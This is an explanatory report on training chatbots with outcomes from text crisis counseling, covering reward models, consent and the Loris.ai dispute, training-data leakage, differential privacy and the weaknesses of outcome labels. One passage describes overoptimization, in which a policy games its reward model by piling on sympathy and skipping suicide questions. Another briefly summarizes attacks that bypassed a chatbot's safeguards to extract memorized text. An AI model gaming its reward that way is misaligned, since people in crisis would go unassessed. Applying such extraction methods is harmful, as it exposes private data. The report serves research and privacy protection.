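# Training AI models on the outcomes of human crisis counseling conversations

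## How text crisis services work and how chat models are trained

Text crisis services offer support by text message or online chat to people in acute distress, including people thinking about suicide. The person who writes in (the texter) exchanges messages with a trained human (the counselor), often a volunteer. Because conversations are written, the service has a full transcript of each one. Sometimes it also has a record of how the conversation turned out, such as the texter's answer to a survey or the fact that the texter stopped replying halfway through. A recorded value like this for a whole conversation is called an outcome label.

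AI chatbots now also receive many messages from people in crisis. Developers train these systems to reply well largely by having people judge which of several possible replies is better. A model might also be trained on crisis service records to learn from the conversations that left texters calmer. Its training would then reflect the effects of help as well as opinions about it. Whether outcome labels could replace human ratings or only supplement them depends on what happens in a counseling conversation and on what data the training method requires.

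### A conversation on Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is a free, 24-hour service in the United States, and researchers have used its transcripts in some of the largest studies of crisis counseling. A conversation starts when someone texts a word such as HOME to the service's number. According to *The Short Version*, an older guide for people thinking of texting, the wait for a counselor is usually under five minutes but can be longer at busy times. The counselor then introduces themselves, reflects on what the texter has written so far and invites them to share more at their own pace.

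The counselor's goal is fairly modest. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes it as guiding the texter toward a calmer state of mind, in which they are better able to cope. Counselors aren't expected to resolve problems such as debt or a troubled marriage in a few dozen text messages. They hope for de-escalation, which means a fall in the texter's distress or suicidal feeling during the conversation.

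Counselors have to balance responding to what the texter has already said with moving the conversation forward. To respond, they can rephrase what the texter said to show understanding, or point out something the texter has done well. To move forward, they can ask what has helped before or whom the texter could confide in. Counselors are trained to draw coping strategies out of the texter rather than give specific recommendations. A counselor who moves ahead too fast may never build rapport, while one who only responds to what has been said may leave the texter going over the same worries.

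Counselors are normally expected to address the texter's situation first and solve problems later. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also found this order in the transcripts. They divided conversations into five equal parts and found that counselors' messages focused more on moving forward as the conversation went on. The exception is texters who may be suicidal. The counselor starts a risk assessment immediately by asking them directly about suicidal thoughts, which happened in 30% of the conversations. If the danger seems immediate, the service can start what it calls an active rescue. *How to help someone feel better* (Clark and Althoff, 2016), which used an earlier and smaller set of conversations, reports at least one rescue on an average day.

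Ideally, the conversation ends in closure, when texter and counselor agree that the texter has reached a calm, safe place. Some texters stop replying before then (disengagement), and others resist the ending and keep returning to their concerns. Conversations in the 2020 study averaged 25 messages, with 29 words in a typical counselor message and 24 in a typical texter message, or around 660 words per conversation. Clark and Althoff report a higher average of 43 messages, but they counted only conversations in which the texter answered the closing question, and people who stay longer may also be more willing to answer. The comparison is loose because the two samples come from different years.

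The closing question in Clark and Althoff's data was "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" The 2020 study used a survey question about whether the conversation had been helpful, and 26% of conversations had an answer. These are different outcomes, and outcome labels also vary in how well they measure what they are meant to.

Most text crisis counselors are not clinicians. Crisis Text Line accepts volunteers aged 18 or over, runs a background check on them and asks them to commit to 200 hours of conversations, which they can do from home. In the 2020 account, training took 30 hours. The service now advertises a free course of about 15 hours over two weeks, with video modules, quizzes, role plays and observation shifts. The shorter course may be just as good, but transcripts pooled from several years come from counselors who did not all have the same training.

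A trained supervisor supports volunteers during their shifts. *Supervisors & Coaches*, an older description of the service's staff, says that supervisors hold an advanced degree in a field such as psychology or social work and have experience of crisis intervention. A counselor may write a message after taking a supervisor's advice, and transcripts used as training data would not include that advice. Crisis Text Line's *Policies and Guidelines* require counselors to keep to the skills and process taught in training. The transcripts therefore mostly show counselors using one method, with more or less skill, and contain little evidence about methods that counselors were not free to try.

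### How a chat model learns to reply

Many people already take crises to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it reported more than 900 million weekly users. NPR multiplied the suicide figure by that number in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) and got over 1.35 million people a week. The entire archive open to Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil held a little over 1.5 million conversations. NPR's figure is rough because the percentage is some months older than the user count, and because OpenAI warns that any detector sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will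 also flag some harmless ones. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told no one about it. The survey asked about mental health advice of any kind, so most of these users may not have been in crisis.

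Developers first train the model behind a chatbot on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a frightened person with care. It develops that tendency through several further stages of training.

The first method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations that contain good replies and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each word of those replies, given the conversation and the words before it. People can write the replies for this purpose, but crisis transcripts could also be used, with the counselor's messages as the replies to imitate. Plain imitation gives every example the same weight, so unless somebody sorts the examples first, a clumsy message sent before the texter abruptly left counts as much as a message that helped.

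The next stage of training uses preference ratings. A human rater reads a conversation and two or more replies from the model, then marks the best reply. For sensitive subjects, the rater may be a clinician. Comparing replies is much easier than writing a perfect one, and it also provides information about bad replies, which training by imitation does not.

Human raters are too slow and expensive to judge every reply a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, r, which is higher for replies that raters would tend to prefer. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

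P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and to about 95% if A scores three points higher. During training, the reward model scores both replies in each rated pair, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the rater's actual choice. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters generally like.

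The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the predictions. This type of reward model can therefore rank possible replies to a given message, but its scores have no natural zero, and a score of 4 does not show that a reply is good enough for someone in danger.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model, called the policy in this setting, writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process tends to go wrong if nothing limits it. The reward model learned from a limited set of replies, and its scores for unusual ones are little better than guesses, so a policy trained hard to raise its score will drift toward replies the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model had picked up the raters' preference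 for warm phrases, the policy might learn to pile on sympathy and never ask about suicide. This problem, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, is called overoptimization.

Developers hold the drift in check with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. In a common version the policy is trying to maximize, on average,

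r(reply) − β × log( p_new(reply) / p_start(reply) )

Here p_new is the probability the policy now gives the reply, p_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become four times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14 points, and the change is worthwhile only if the reply scores at least that much better than the alternatives. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began but limits how much it can learn from the reward, and no formula gives the right balance.

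### What a rating and an outcome label each record

In principle, the score used in reinforcement learning could come from a model that predicts how a texter will feel at the end of the conversation, rather than from raters' preferences. But preference data and outcome data differ a great deal, and most of the difficulties of training on outcomes come from that difference.

A preference rating is an onlooker's judgment of one reply. The rater sees what came before the reply and nothing after it, since in most cases the conversation stops there. Raters are not in distress and have to imagine how the words would strike someone who is. An outcome label covers a whole conversation and often comes from the texter. It reflects things an onlooker cannot see, such as whether a kindly worded question felt like an interrogation. But it is given only once, at the end. An average Crisis Text Line conversation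 contains about a dozen counselor messages, assuming counselor and texter take turns, and the answer "better" does not show which of them helped, or whether any did.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Developers can ask raters to compare whole conversations, and a chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up button is judging a single reply to their own message. Disengagement is also an outcome label, although it doesn't record anyone's stated opinion.

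Developers have been moving from single messages toward whole conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes training its models to notice warning signs that build up gradually, because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. In its internal tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The tests still measured whether the model replied as its developers intended, not how a person felt afterwards.

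Outside testing has a similar limit. Transluce, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users in crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, although a few would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note to relatives. This is real progress in avoiding replies that an expert can recognize as harmful. The tests provide much less evidence about whether acceptable replies help people, because a simulated user has no distress to relieve.

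Outcome labels could in principle fill that gap, but they do not fit the training method described above very neatly. The Bradley-Terry formula requires two replies to the same message. A crisis transcript contains only the reply the counselor sent, not how the texter would have felt after a different one. Researchers could pair a conversation that ended well with one that ended badly, but the two scores would belong to different people with different troubles, and the better ending may have had nothing to do with the counselor.

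## Obtaining crisis conversations with consent and protecting the people in them

Anyone who wants to train a model on crisis transcripts must first establish whether the people in them agreed to it and whether the trained model could reveal what they wrote. Missing consent is harder to fix than weak security, because a service can improve its security at any time but can't easily ask the people behind several million old conversations for permission.

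### Consent given in a crisis

In most research on people, a researcher explains what will happen to the data, and the participant can refuse without penalty and withdraw later. A crisis service can hardly offer this. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, starting a conversation counts as agreeing to the policy, and anyone who disagrees may not use the service. The service's chief executive writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025) that every texter gets a link to the policy, which opens with a plain-language summary. That is better than burying the terms, but a person thinking about suicide is unlikely to weigh up data sharing, some texters are children, and the only way to refuse is to go without the service's help.

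Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer, argues that research consent requires more than accepting terms of service. In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024), he notes that Crisis Text Line itself required outside researchers to get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for ethical problems. Such boards can waive consent when the data no longer identifies anyone, so in practice research on crisis transcripts often depends more on a board's judgment than on the texter's agreement. Reierson also doubts that the volunteers, who appear in the transcripts too, ever gave informed consent. Trujillo replies that all volunteers had to accept policies disclosing that the service might share anonymized data with researchers.

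Agreeing to research doesn't obviously mean agreeing to train a chatbot. An ordinary study produces general findings, while a trained model may retain passages from particular conversations and stay in use for years. The two overlap, however, because some research involves training models. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, trained language models on Crisis Text Line conversations to predict which volunteers would get better at the work. They had ethics approval, kept the models in-house and stated that they were not using generative AI to replace counselors. A texter who was happy to help train volunteers might well object to having the same conversation used for a public chatbot. Selling the chatbot would also raise the question of who should profit.

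One remedy is to ask for separate consent to training after the conversation ends. Crisis Text Line may already ask texters for permission before publishing their survey feedback. But if texters consented at the same rate as they answered the survey in Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's data (26%), a developer would lose about three-quarters of the conversations. Texters who leave abruptly would also never see the question, so the remaining data would contain few of the bad endings that a model needs for comparison. A message sent some days later might reach more of these people, but on a shared phone it could reveal to someone else that they had sought help.

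### The Loris.ai case

The best-documented dispute over reuse of crisis conversations concerns Loris.ai, a company that Crisis Text Line founded to make customer service software. In February 2016, according to archived pages that Reierson cites, Crisis Text Line promised researchers that it would never share data for commercial use. By July 2017 the promise had disappeared from its website. Loris.ai was founded that November, and in January 2018 it obtained a license to use de-identified transcripts of crisis conversations. The same person was chief executive of both organizations. Reierson campaigns for reform of Crisis Text Line, so he is not a neutral source, but his account relies largely on public records and archived web pages.

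Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, stating that Loris.ai was the only for-profit partner to have received fully scrubbed datasets. The service's software removed names, addresses, city names, zip codes, phone numbers and social media handles, among other details, and erred on the side of removing too much. The service also cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had once called it "a model steward of personal data".

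EPIC (2022) rejected this use of its words within days. The praise came from a 2018 letter supporting the service's application to the Federal Communications Commission for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based the praise on a discussion of how the service scrubbed data for academic research, without a technical review, and had not known about the arrangement with Loris.ai. EPIC considers commercial use of such intimate messages unethical, however thoroughly the service scrubs them and however it words its terms of service.

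The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Scrubbing makes it harder to recognize a texter, and the documents don't show that anyone was identified through Loris.ai. EPIC objected to what the data was used for, which scrubbing doesn't change. Someone who texted about wanting to die did not, by doing so, agree to help a company handle annoyed customers, even if nobody could trace the message to them.

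Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Crisis Text Line asking it to end its data-sharing arrangement with Loris.ai. The service did so that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. It announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris.ai to delete the data and had added a short summary to its terms, and promised to test better ways for texters to consent. One board member admitted on Twitter to being "wrong" to agree to the relationship, according to BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. In March 2022, Carr also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the service's consent practices.

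Trujillo's later account adds that the service cut all ties with Loris.ai in 2022, required it to return or delete the data, and made no financial gain from the relationship. Loris.ai had not accessed any data since early 2020. Neither Trujillo nor the 2022 announcement mentions the software that Loris.ai had already developed with the conversations. This is a large omission, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy the algorithms they built from data as well as the data itself, as it did in a 2022 settlement with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) over children's data.

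In 2019 the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published an account of the service's data-sharing pilot as a model of good practice. Reierson showed that several of the authors had undeclared ties to the service and that their account didn't mention Loris.ai. The journal eventually corrected the conflict-of-interest statement, but its editors saw no grounds for a retraction, according to the blog post *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025). In their reply, *Science and Ethics Advance Through Publication, Critique, and Refinement*, Pisani and co-authors accepted that the critique raised important questions. At least one member of the service's own data ethics committee has said that nobody told the committee about the plans for Loris.ai, so it could not have acted as an outside check on them.

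Crisis Text Line's current privacy policy is clearer than the old terms but still broad. It allows the service to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason", and doesn't ban commercial use or mention training AI models. The service keeps identifying details for up to seven years and anonymized data indefinitely. Texters can send DELETE to have their transcripts removed, but the service cannot take back anonymized data it has already shared. It also keeps counselors' side of the conversation, under its *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy*. A developer who relied only on these terms would probably have formal permission, but would be asking texters to accept roughly what caused the outcry in 2022.

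### How researchers protect transcripts, and what it costs

Most research groups begin with de-identification, the removal of details that point to a particular person. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful recent example from Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. The recordings never left the helpline, because a voice identifies the speaker even after editing. Speech recognition software on the premises transcribed the calls, a second model removed the names of people, places and organizations, and the research team received only the redacted text.

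Even without names, a transcript may describe an unusual accident or a family that neighbors would recognize. Heavier redaction lowers this risk but removes information that a model could learn from, such as whether the texter was writing from school or which friend they agreed to call. Anonymity also limits which outcomes researchers can use as labels. The Lebanese helpline's records can't be linked to national identifiers, so researchers can't use them to find out whether a caller later reached a clinic or died by suicide.

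Researchers also protect the data through contracts and by limiting where it is stored and processed. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief under a signed data use agreement, a contract that limits what researchers may do with the data. They received the text already de-identified and processed it locally, sending none to an outside AI provider. Nguyen and colleagues kept more than 1.5 million conversations on internal servers that only they could access.

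Researchers who cannot send transcripts to an outside company usually have to settle for a weaker model, because they cannot use that company's best ones. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the obstacles to applying recent methods. Their training took about two days on three graphics processors. Gong and colleagues chose a model with only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because it offered the best balance between accuracy and the computing power required. Larger models can also be used locally. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned openly available models with 70 billion parameters on their redacted calls. The size of the model depends largely on how much computing equipment the researchers can set up where the data is kept.

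Restricted access also allows only a few human checks of the labels and makes results hard to verify. Nguyen and colleagues released their code with a demonstration on public data, but even the redacted conversations are too private to publish. Other groups have to apply to the service for access. Stanford SNAP, the research group that produced the earlier study by Clark and Althoff, directs anyone who wants its dataset of over 13 million messages to Crisis Text Line. The service therefore decides who may check research on its own work. An independent audit on the service's own servers could partly make up for this.

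### What a trained model can leak

Releasing a model trained on crisis transcripts can expose their contents, even if the transcripts themselves stay on a secure server. The model may memorize the exact wording of passages that are unusual or repeated often in the training data. An attacker can then try to recover a passage by prompting the model with its beginning, or by generating thousands of outputs and looking for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

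Such attacks work on commercial chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) describes getting around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovering about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. This is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of the novel are all over the internet, while a crisis conversation would normally appear in the training data once. But developers often fine-tune a model on the same small dataset several times, which reintroduces some repetition.

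A second result is closer to the case of crisis transcripts because it concerns the much smaller datasets that developers use in the later stages of training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model often produced close copies of its training examples, including examples from reinforcement learning. Searching for exact matches would have missed at least nine-tenths of the copies they found, because many differed in trivial ways. A developer who tests for leaks only by searching for exact matches could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

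The privacy risk depends partly on what the model outputs. A model that writes replies can repeat a texter's words to anyone who uses it. A reward model outputs only a number, so it reveals much less, although an attacker with access to it might still work out whether a particular conversation was in its training data. Developers could keep the reward model in-house and release only the chat model it helped to train. As long as the chat model isn't trained on the transcripts itself, this is safer than having it imitate them, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

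### A mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, in the form of a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, which must include some randomness. Let D be a dataset that contains a certain texter's conversations and D′ the same dataset without them, and let S be any set of possible results, for example all the models that would complete a given opening with that texter's own words. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets (in either order) and every S,

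P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Suppose a model trained without the texter's conversations would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the opening with those words. If the conversations are included in training, the guarantee, ignoring δ, limits that chance as follows.

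| ε | Largest factor allowed (e^ε) | Largest chance after including the texter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 29.8% |

At an ε of 1, the texter's risk remains tiny. At an ε of 8, a value developers use in practice, the formula gives a worst-case chance of a leak of almost one in three. Actual attacks on such models usually achieve far less, but a developer who reports an ε of 8 is relying more on the weakness of known attacks than on the mathematical guarantee.

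The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of data. If D and D′ differ by a single message, a person who wrote several messages gets much weaker protection, because the values of ε add up. An average Crisis Text Line conversation contains about 12 messages from the texter. With an ε of 1 for each message, the ε for the whole conversation is 12, which allows the probability of a given result to differ by a factor of about 163,000. Using whole conversations as the unit helps, but the ε for a texter with five conversations is still five times as large. The unit should therefore be the person, with all their conversations counted together.

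This is difficult for an anonymous service, because someone has to know which conversations belong to the same texter. The service could replace each phone number with a random code before researchers see the data. Protecting counselors in the same way is harder. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 23% of counselors held more than 125 conversations, and hiding everything one of these counselors contributed would also hide much of what the model is supposed to learn.

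Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one unit can shift the model at each training step, then adding random noise, which makes the model worse. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start, at an ε of at most 2. By Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its unit was a stretch of text about as long as an average crisis conversation, so the guarantee did not cover everything a person contributed. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy reduces performance less, because the model has already learned the language from public text. But noise hides rare patterns first, and the rare conversations on a crisis service include those in which someone is in immediate danger.

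### Synthetic conversations as a substitute

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by having a language model invent the conversations. If the model has never seen a crisis transcript, its conversations can't expose any texter, and developers can share them freely and test software on them before requesting access to real data. But Gong and colleagues found that synthetic conversations differed from real ones in the finer patterns, though they matched some overall emotional trends.

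A more basic objection to training on simulated outcomes is that when a simulated texter reports feeling better, the report is another model's guess about how people react to counselors. Training on such reports teaches a model to write replies that lead the simulator to report improvement.

A generator of synthetic conversations that is trained on real transcripts could learn which endings followed which conversations, but it could also memorize the transcripts, which brings back the original privacy problem. Training the generator with differential privacy addresses this, and the same guarantee covers everything it then writes. However, the noise added during training blurs the link between what counselors wrote and how texters felt afterwards, which is the information a developer wants from the data. Synthetic conversations are therefore useful for preparing a study and for letting outsiders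 try out its methods, but a claim that a model helps people has to be based on real outcomes.

### What the law requires

US health privacy law leaves wide gaps in the protection of crisis conversations. The main federal statute, HIPAA, covers health plans, data clearinghouses and providers that bill for care, and it does not apply to most consumer apps, as Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*. It would normally not cover a free crisis service that bills no insurer either. Even a provider covered by HIPAA may share data freely if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or if the provider removes 18 listed types of identifier and does not know of anything left that could identify someone. The FTC can act against companies that mislead people about their data, and it has issued orders against the online therapy company BetterHelp and the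 telehealth company Cerebral. That power does little to protect a texter whose service openly reserves the right to share anonymized conversations.

The European Union is stricter by default. Its General Data Protection Regulation treats health information as a special category, which an organization may use only with explicit consent or on another listed ground, such as scientific research with suitable safeguards. Data in which codes replace names is generally still covered, although properly anonymous data is exempt. The EU's data protection authorities stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. For it to count, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, so the leakage tests described above matter legally in Europe. From 2029 a separate law, the European Health Data Space,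 will let approved applicants use certain health records in secure computing environments, including for training AI.

Several US states have passed laws on AI and therapy, mostly about what chatbots may do. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from conducting therapy and requires written consent before a licensed therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The law does not directly regulate training and probably does not cover volunteer text services, but few crisis services' current agreements would meet its consent standard. Utah's 2025 law restricts how companies that run mental health chatbots can sell or share what users write. It also offers a legal defense to companies that document their training data, among other steps. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure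 for responding to suicidal users but does not address training data.

Because companies have so few duties to disclose, outsiders can find it hard to learn what a mental health chatbot was trained on. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Are Training on Real Therapy Sessions* (August 2026) names one company, Lyra Health, but gives no source for the claim. The article refers variously to clinician dialogues, therapy transcripts and "curated scripts", which could mean recordings of patients or exercises written by clinicians. Its main statistic, that 77% of psychologists have clients who use chatbots for emotional support, comes from an American Psychological Association survey. But Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* gives 77% as the share whose patients use AI for any purpose, in some cases just for fun or companionship. Yesil Science offers no evidence that any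 company has trained a chatbot on patients' sessions, and does not mention crisis conversations with recorded outcomes.

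## Choosing an outcome label and checking what it measures

A developer with lawful access to crisis transcripts still has to decide which conversations went well. Services and researchers have used at least half a dozen labels for success, and these can give different results for the same conversation. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analyzed survey answers from 85,877 people who texted Crisis Text Line between October 2017 and October 2018. Nearly 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, but just under half felt less suicidal afterwards. At least roughly four in ten therefore found it helpful without feeling less suicidal. A developer who trained a model on the "helpful" answer would be counting all of those conversations as successes.

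### Asking the texter

The simplest label is the texter's answer when asked whether they feel better, the same or worse. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, had answers for 15,555 of 80,885 conversations, or 19.2%. They counted "better" as a success and merged "same" with "worse", because they wanted to know what makes things better. The merger loses information that a developer would want, because a texter who felt no better but had agreed to stay with a friend overnight gets the same label as one whom the conversation upset. The answers also depend on the subject, with 57% of texters feeling better after conversations about suicide and 71% after conversations about family.

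Crisis Text Line later asked texters a yes-or-no question, "Did you find this conversation helpful?" Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, report that 29% of conversations received a rating and that 87% of the ratings were positive. The question is about the service more than the texter's state, and people can be grateful for a kind conversation that changed nothing. It also produces few negative examples, since only about four in every 100 conversations received a "no".

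The survey that Gould and colleagues used in 2022 also asked whether texters felt more, less or equally hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal. But the service doesn't send the survey after an active rescue, and the researchers received no surveys from conversations with fewer than ten messages. The most dangerous conversations and the shortest ones therefore have no labels from this survey.

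All these questions come only at the end, so they rely on texters to remember how they felt before. The Dutch suicide prevention service 113 asks at both ends. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, describe a questionnaire of nine statements covering:

- the urge to kill oneself
- unbearable pain
- hopelessness
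- having given up
- feeling trapped
- being a burden to others
- not belonging
- the desire to live
- being able to kill oneself if one wanted to

The researchers added up the nine scores and labeled a conversation "improved" if the total was lower afterwards. The desire to live has to be reverse-scored for this total to make sense. A fall of one point counts as much as a fall of twenty, and no change counts as a failure. The total can also improve while the most important item gets worse. If a texter's urge to kill themselves rises by one point and their sense of being a burden falls by two, the conversation is labeled "improved" if the other scores don't change. A developer could avoid this by keeping the nine changes as separate labels, or by never counting a conversation as a success if that urge increased.

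The Dutch data covers 6,903 texters, but Salmi and colleagues do not report a response rate. They excluded people who started with the best possible score, since those people could not improve. Many more of the remaining texters had improved than not, so the researchers randomly discarded improved conversations until there were equal numbers of improved and unimproved ones. Balancing the groups helps a model learn to tell them apart, but the model's predicted chance of improvement will be too low for the service's real mix of conversations unless the developer corrects it.

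Scores from a single point in time may be less useful than changes in scores. In *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparison group of texters to 113 who had little or no suicidality, but the questionnaire that texters must complete did not separate low from high suicidality well enough to form one. This may be due more to who contacts a suicide prevention service than to the questionnaire.

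### Reading the outcome from the transcript

Every conversation ends, so a label based on closure or disengagement is never missing. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 72% of conversations reached closure. The rest ended in disengagement, which researchers can detect automatically because counselors follow a set procedure when a texter goes quiet. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) checked whether the counselor's last message contained a stock phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or ended with a question that the texter never answered. A chatbot that doesn't use these phrases would need a different test, so its disengagement rate might not be comparable with the counselors'.

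Disengagement is also an imprecise sign of failure, because the texter's phone may have died or a parent may have walked in. Closure was more common between midnight and 6 a.m. (75%) than between noon and 6 p.m. (68%), perhaps because fewer things interrupt people at night. Some texters value being able to leave. In the interview study *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, one young adult liked being able to send "stop" at any time without feeling guilty about hanging up on someone. A texter can also say a proper goodbye while feeling just as bad as before, so closure is an imprecise sign of success.

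Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil combined two labels, comparing conversations in which the texter disengaged with conversations that the texter rated as helpful. This makes the contrast clearer, but it excludes everyone who said goodbye and ignored the survey, which is probably a large share of all texters.

A language model can grade a conversation's ending on a finer scale. For *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen and colleagues gave an openly available model the last six messages of each conversation, a set of scoring rules and some examples. The model returned a score from 1 (the texter disengages or withdraws) to 5 (the texter is clearly calmer or feels supported, and the conversation reaches closure). Among the conversations they studied most closely, 28% scored 1 or 2 and 52% scored 4 or 5, so this label provides many more examples of bad endings than the "helpful" question does.

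Nguyen and colleagues report 94% agreement between the model's scores and human judgment. One of the researchers picked the better ending in each of 50 pairs of conversations, and the choice matched the model's scores in 47 pairs. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%. The scores in every pair were also at least two points apart, so the test doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a 3 from a 4. In a separate check, 94% of the conversations that ended in disengagement scored 3 or lower.

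A more serious limit is that the human and the model read the same text, and neither had access to how the texter felt. The score is therefore an observer's opinion, much like a preference rating. A developer who trained on it alone would be replacing human raters with an automated one and would learn little from texters themselves.

*Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure distress from the texter's own words. Experienced counselors read 200 transcripts and marked words that signaled distress. Other experts, including people with lived experience, helped refine these into a list of 137 terms. The researchers then divided each conversation into three parts with equal numbers of messages and counted the listed terms in the texter's messages. The average count fell from 3.64 in the first part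 to 2.73 in the second and 1.70 in the last. The drop from first to last was 0.79 standard deviations, about the size conventionally called large.

Distress itself may not have fallen by that much. Word counts ignore context, so "I've calmed down" adds to the distress count because "down" is on the list. The team's separate list for suicidal language includes "safe", so "I feel safe now" adds to the suicidal-language count. Texters also used fewer positive-emotion words toward the end, and conversations with many distress words tended to have many positive ones (a correlation of 0.67). Both patterns would appear if texters wrote shorter messages as the conversation neared its end. Measures based on the share of words rather than the raw count also fell, but by less: 0.39 standard deviations for negative emotion and 0.49 for suffering.

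Mazzer and colleagues argue that their method avoids the selection bias of surveys because it needs no answer from the texter. But they kept only conversations with at least ten messages from the texter, which left 6,618 of 20,569 (32%). This coverage is hardly better than a survey's, and the rule probably excluded many people who left early. The researchers present the work as a feasibility test and recommend checking the word counts against texters' own reports before anyone relies on the counts.

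Counselors could also supply the label. According to slides from Crisis Text Line (2023), volunteers file a report after about 95% of conversations, while about 20% of texters complete the survey. But counselors often cannot tell whether the person feels better. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that counselors thought the person felt better after 56% of 4,573 interventions, thought the person did not feel better after 10%, and were unsure about the other 34%.

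### What the missing answers could hide

Most texters never answer the survey, and the possible error is larger than the high approval ratings suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the service knows that the texter was satisfied in 0.29 × 0.87 = 25% of conversations, and that the texter was dissatisfied in 0.29 × 0.13 = 4%. It has no answer for the remaining 71%. If q is the proportion of these silent texters who were satisfied, then

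share of all texters satisfied = 0.25 + 0.71 × q

The true share of satisfied texters could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the texters who didn't answer were satisfied, to 96%, if all of them were. The width of this range equals the share of missing answers, so collecting more conversations at the same response rate would not narrow it. For the "better, same or worse" question, which 19.2% answered, the range is about 81 percentage points wide.

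Only assumptions or better data can shrink the range.

| Assumption about texters who did not answer | Share of all texters satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 25% to 96% |
| They were no more satisfied than those who answered | 25% to 87% |
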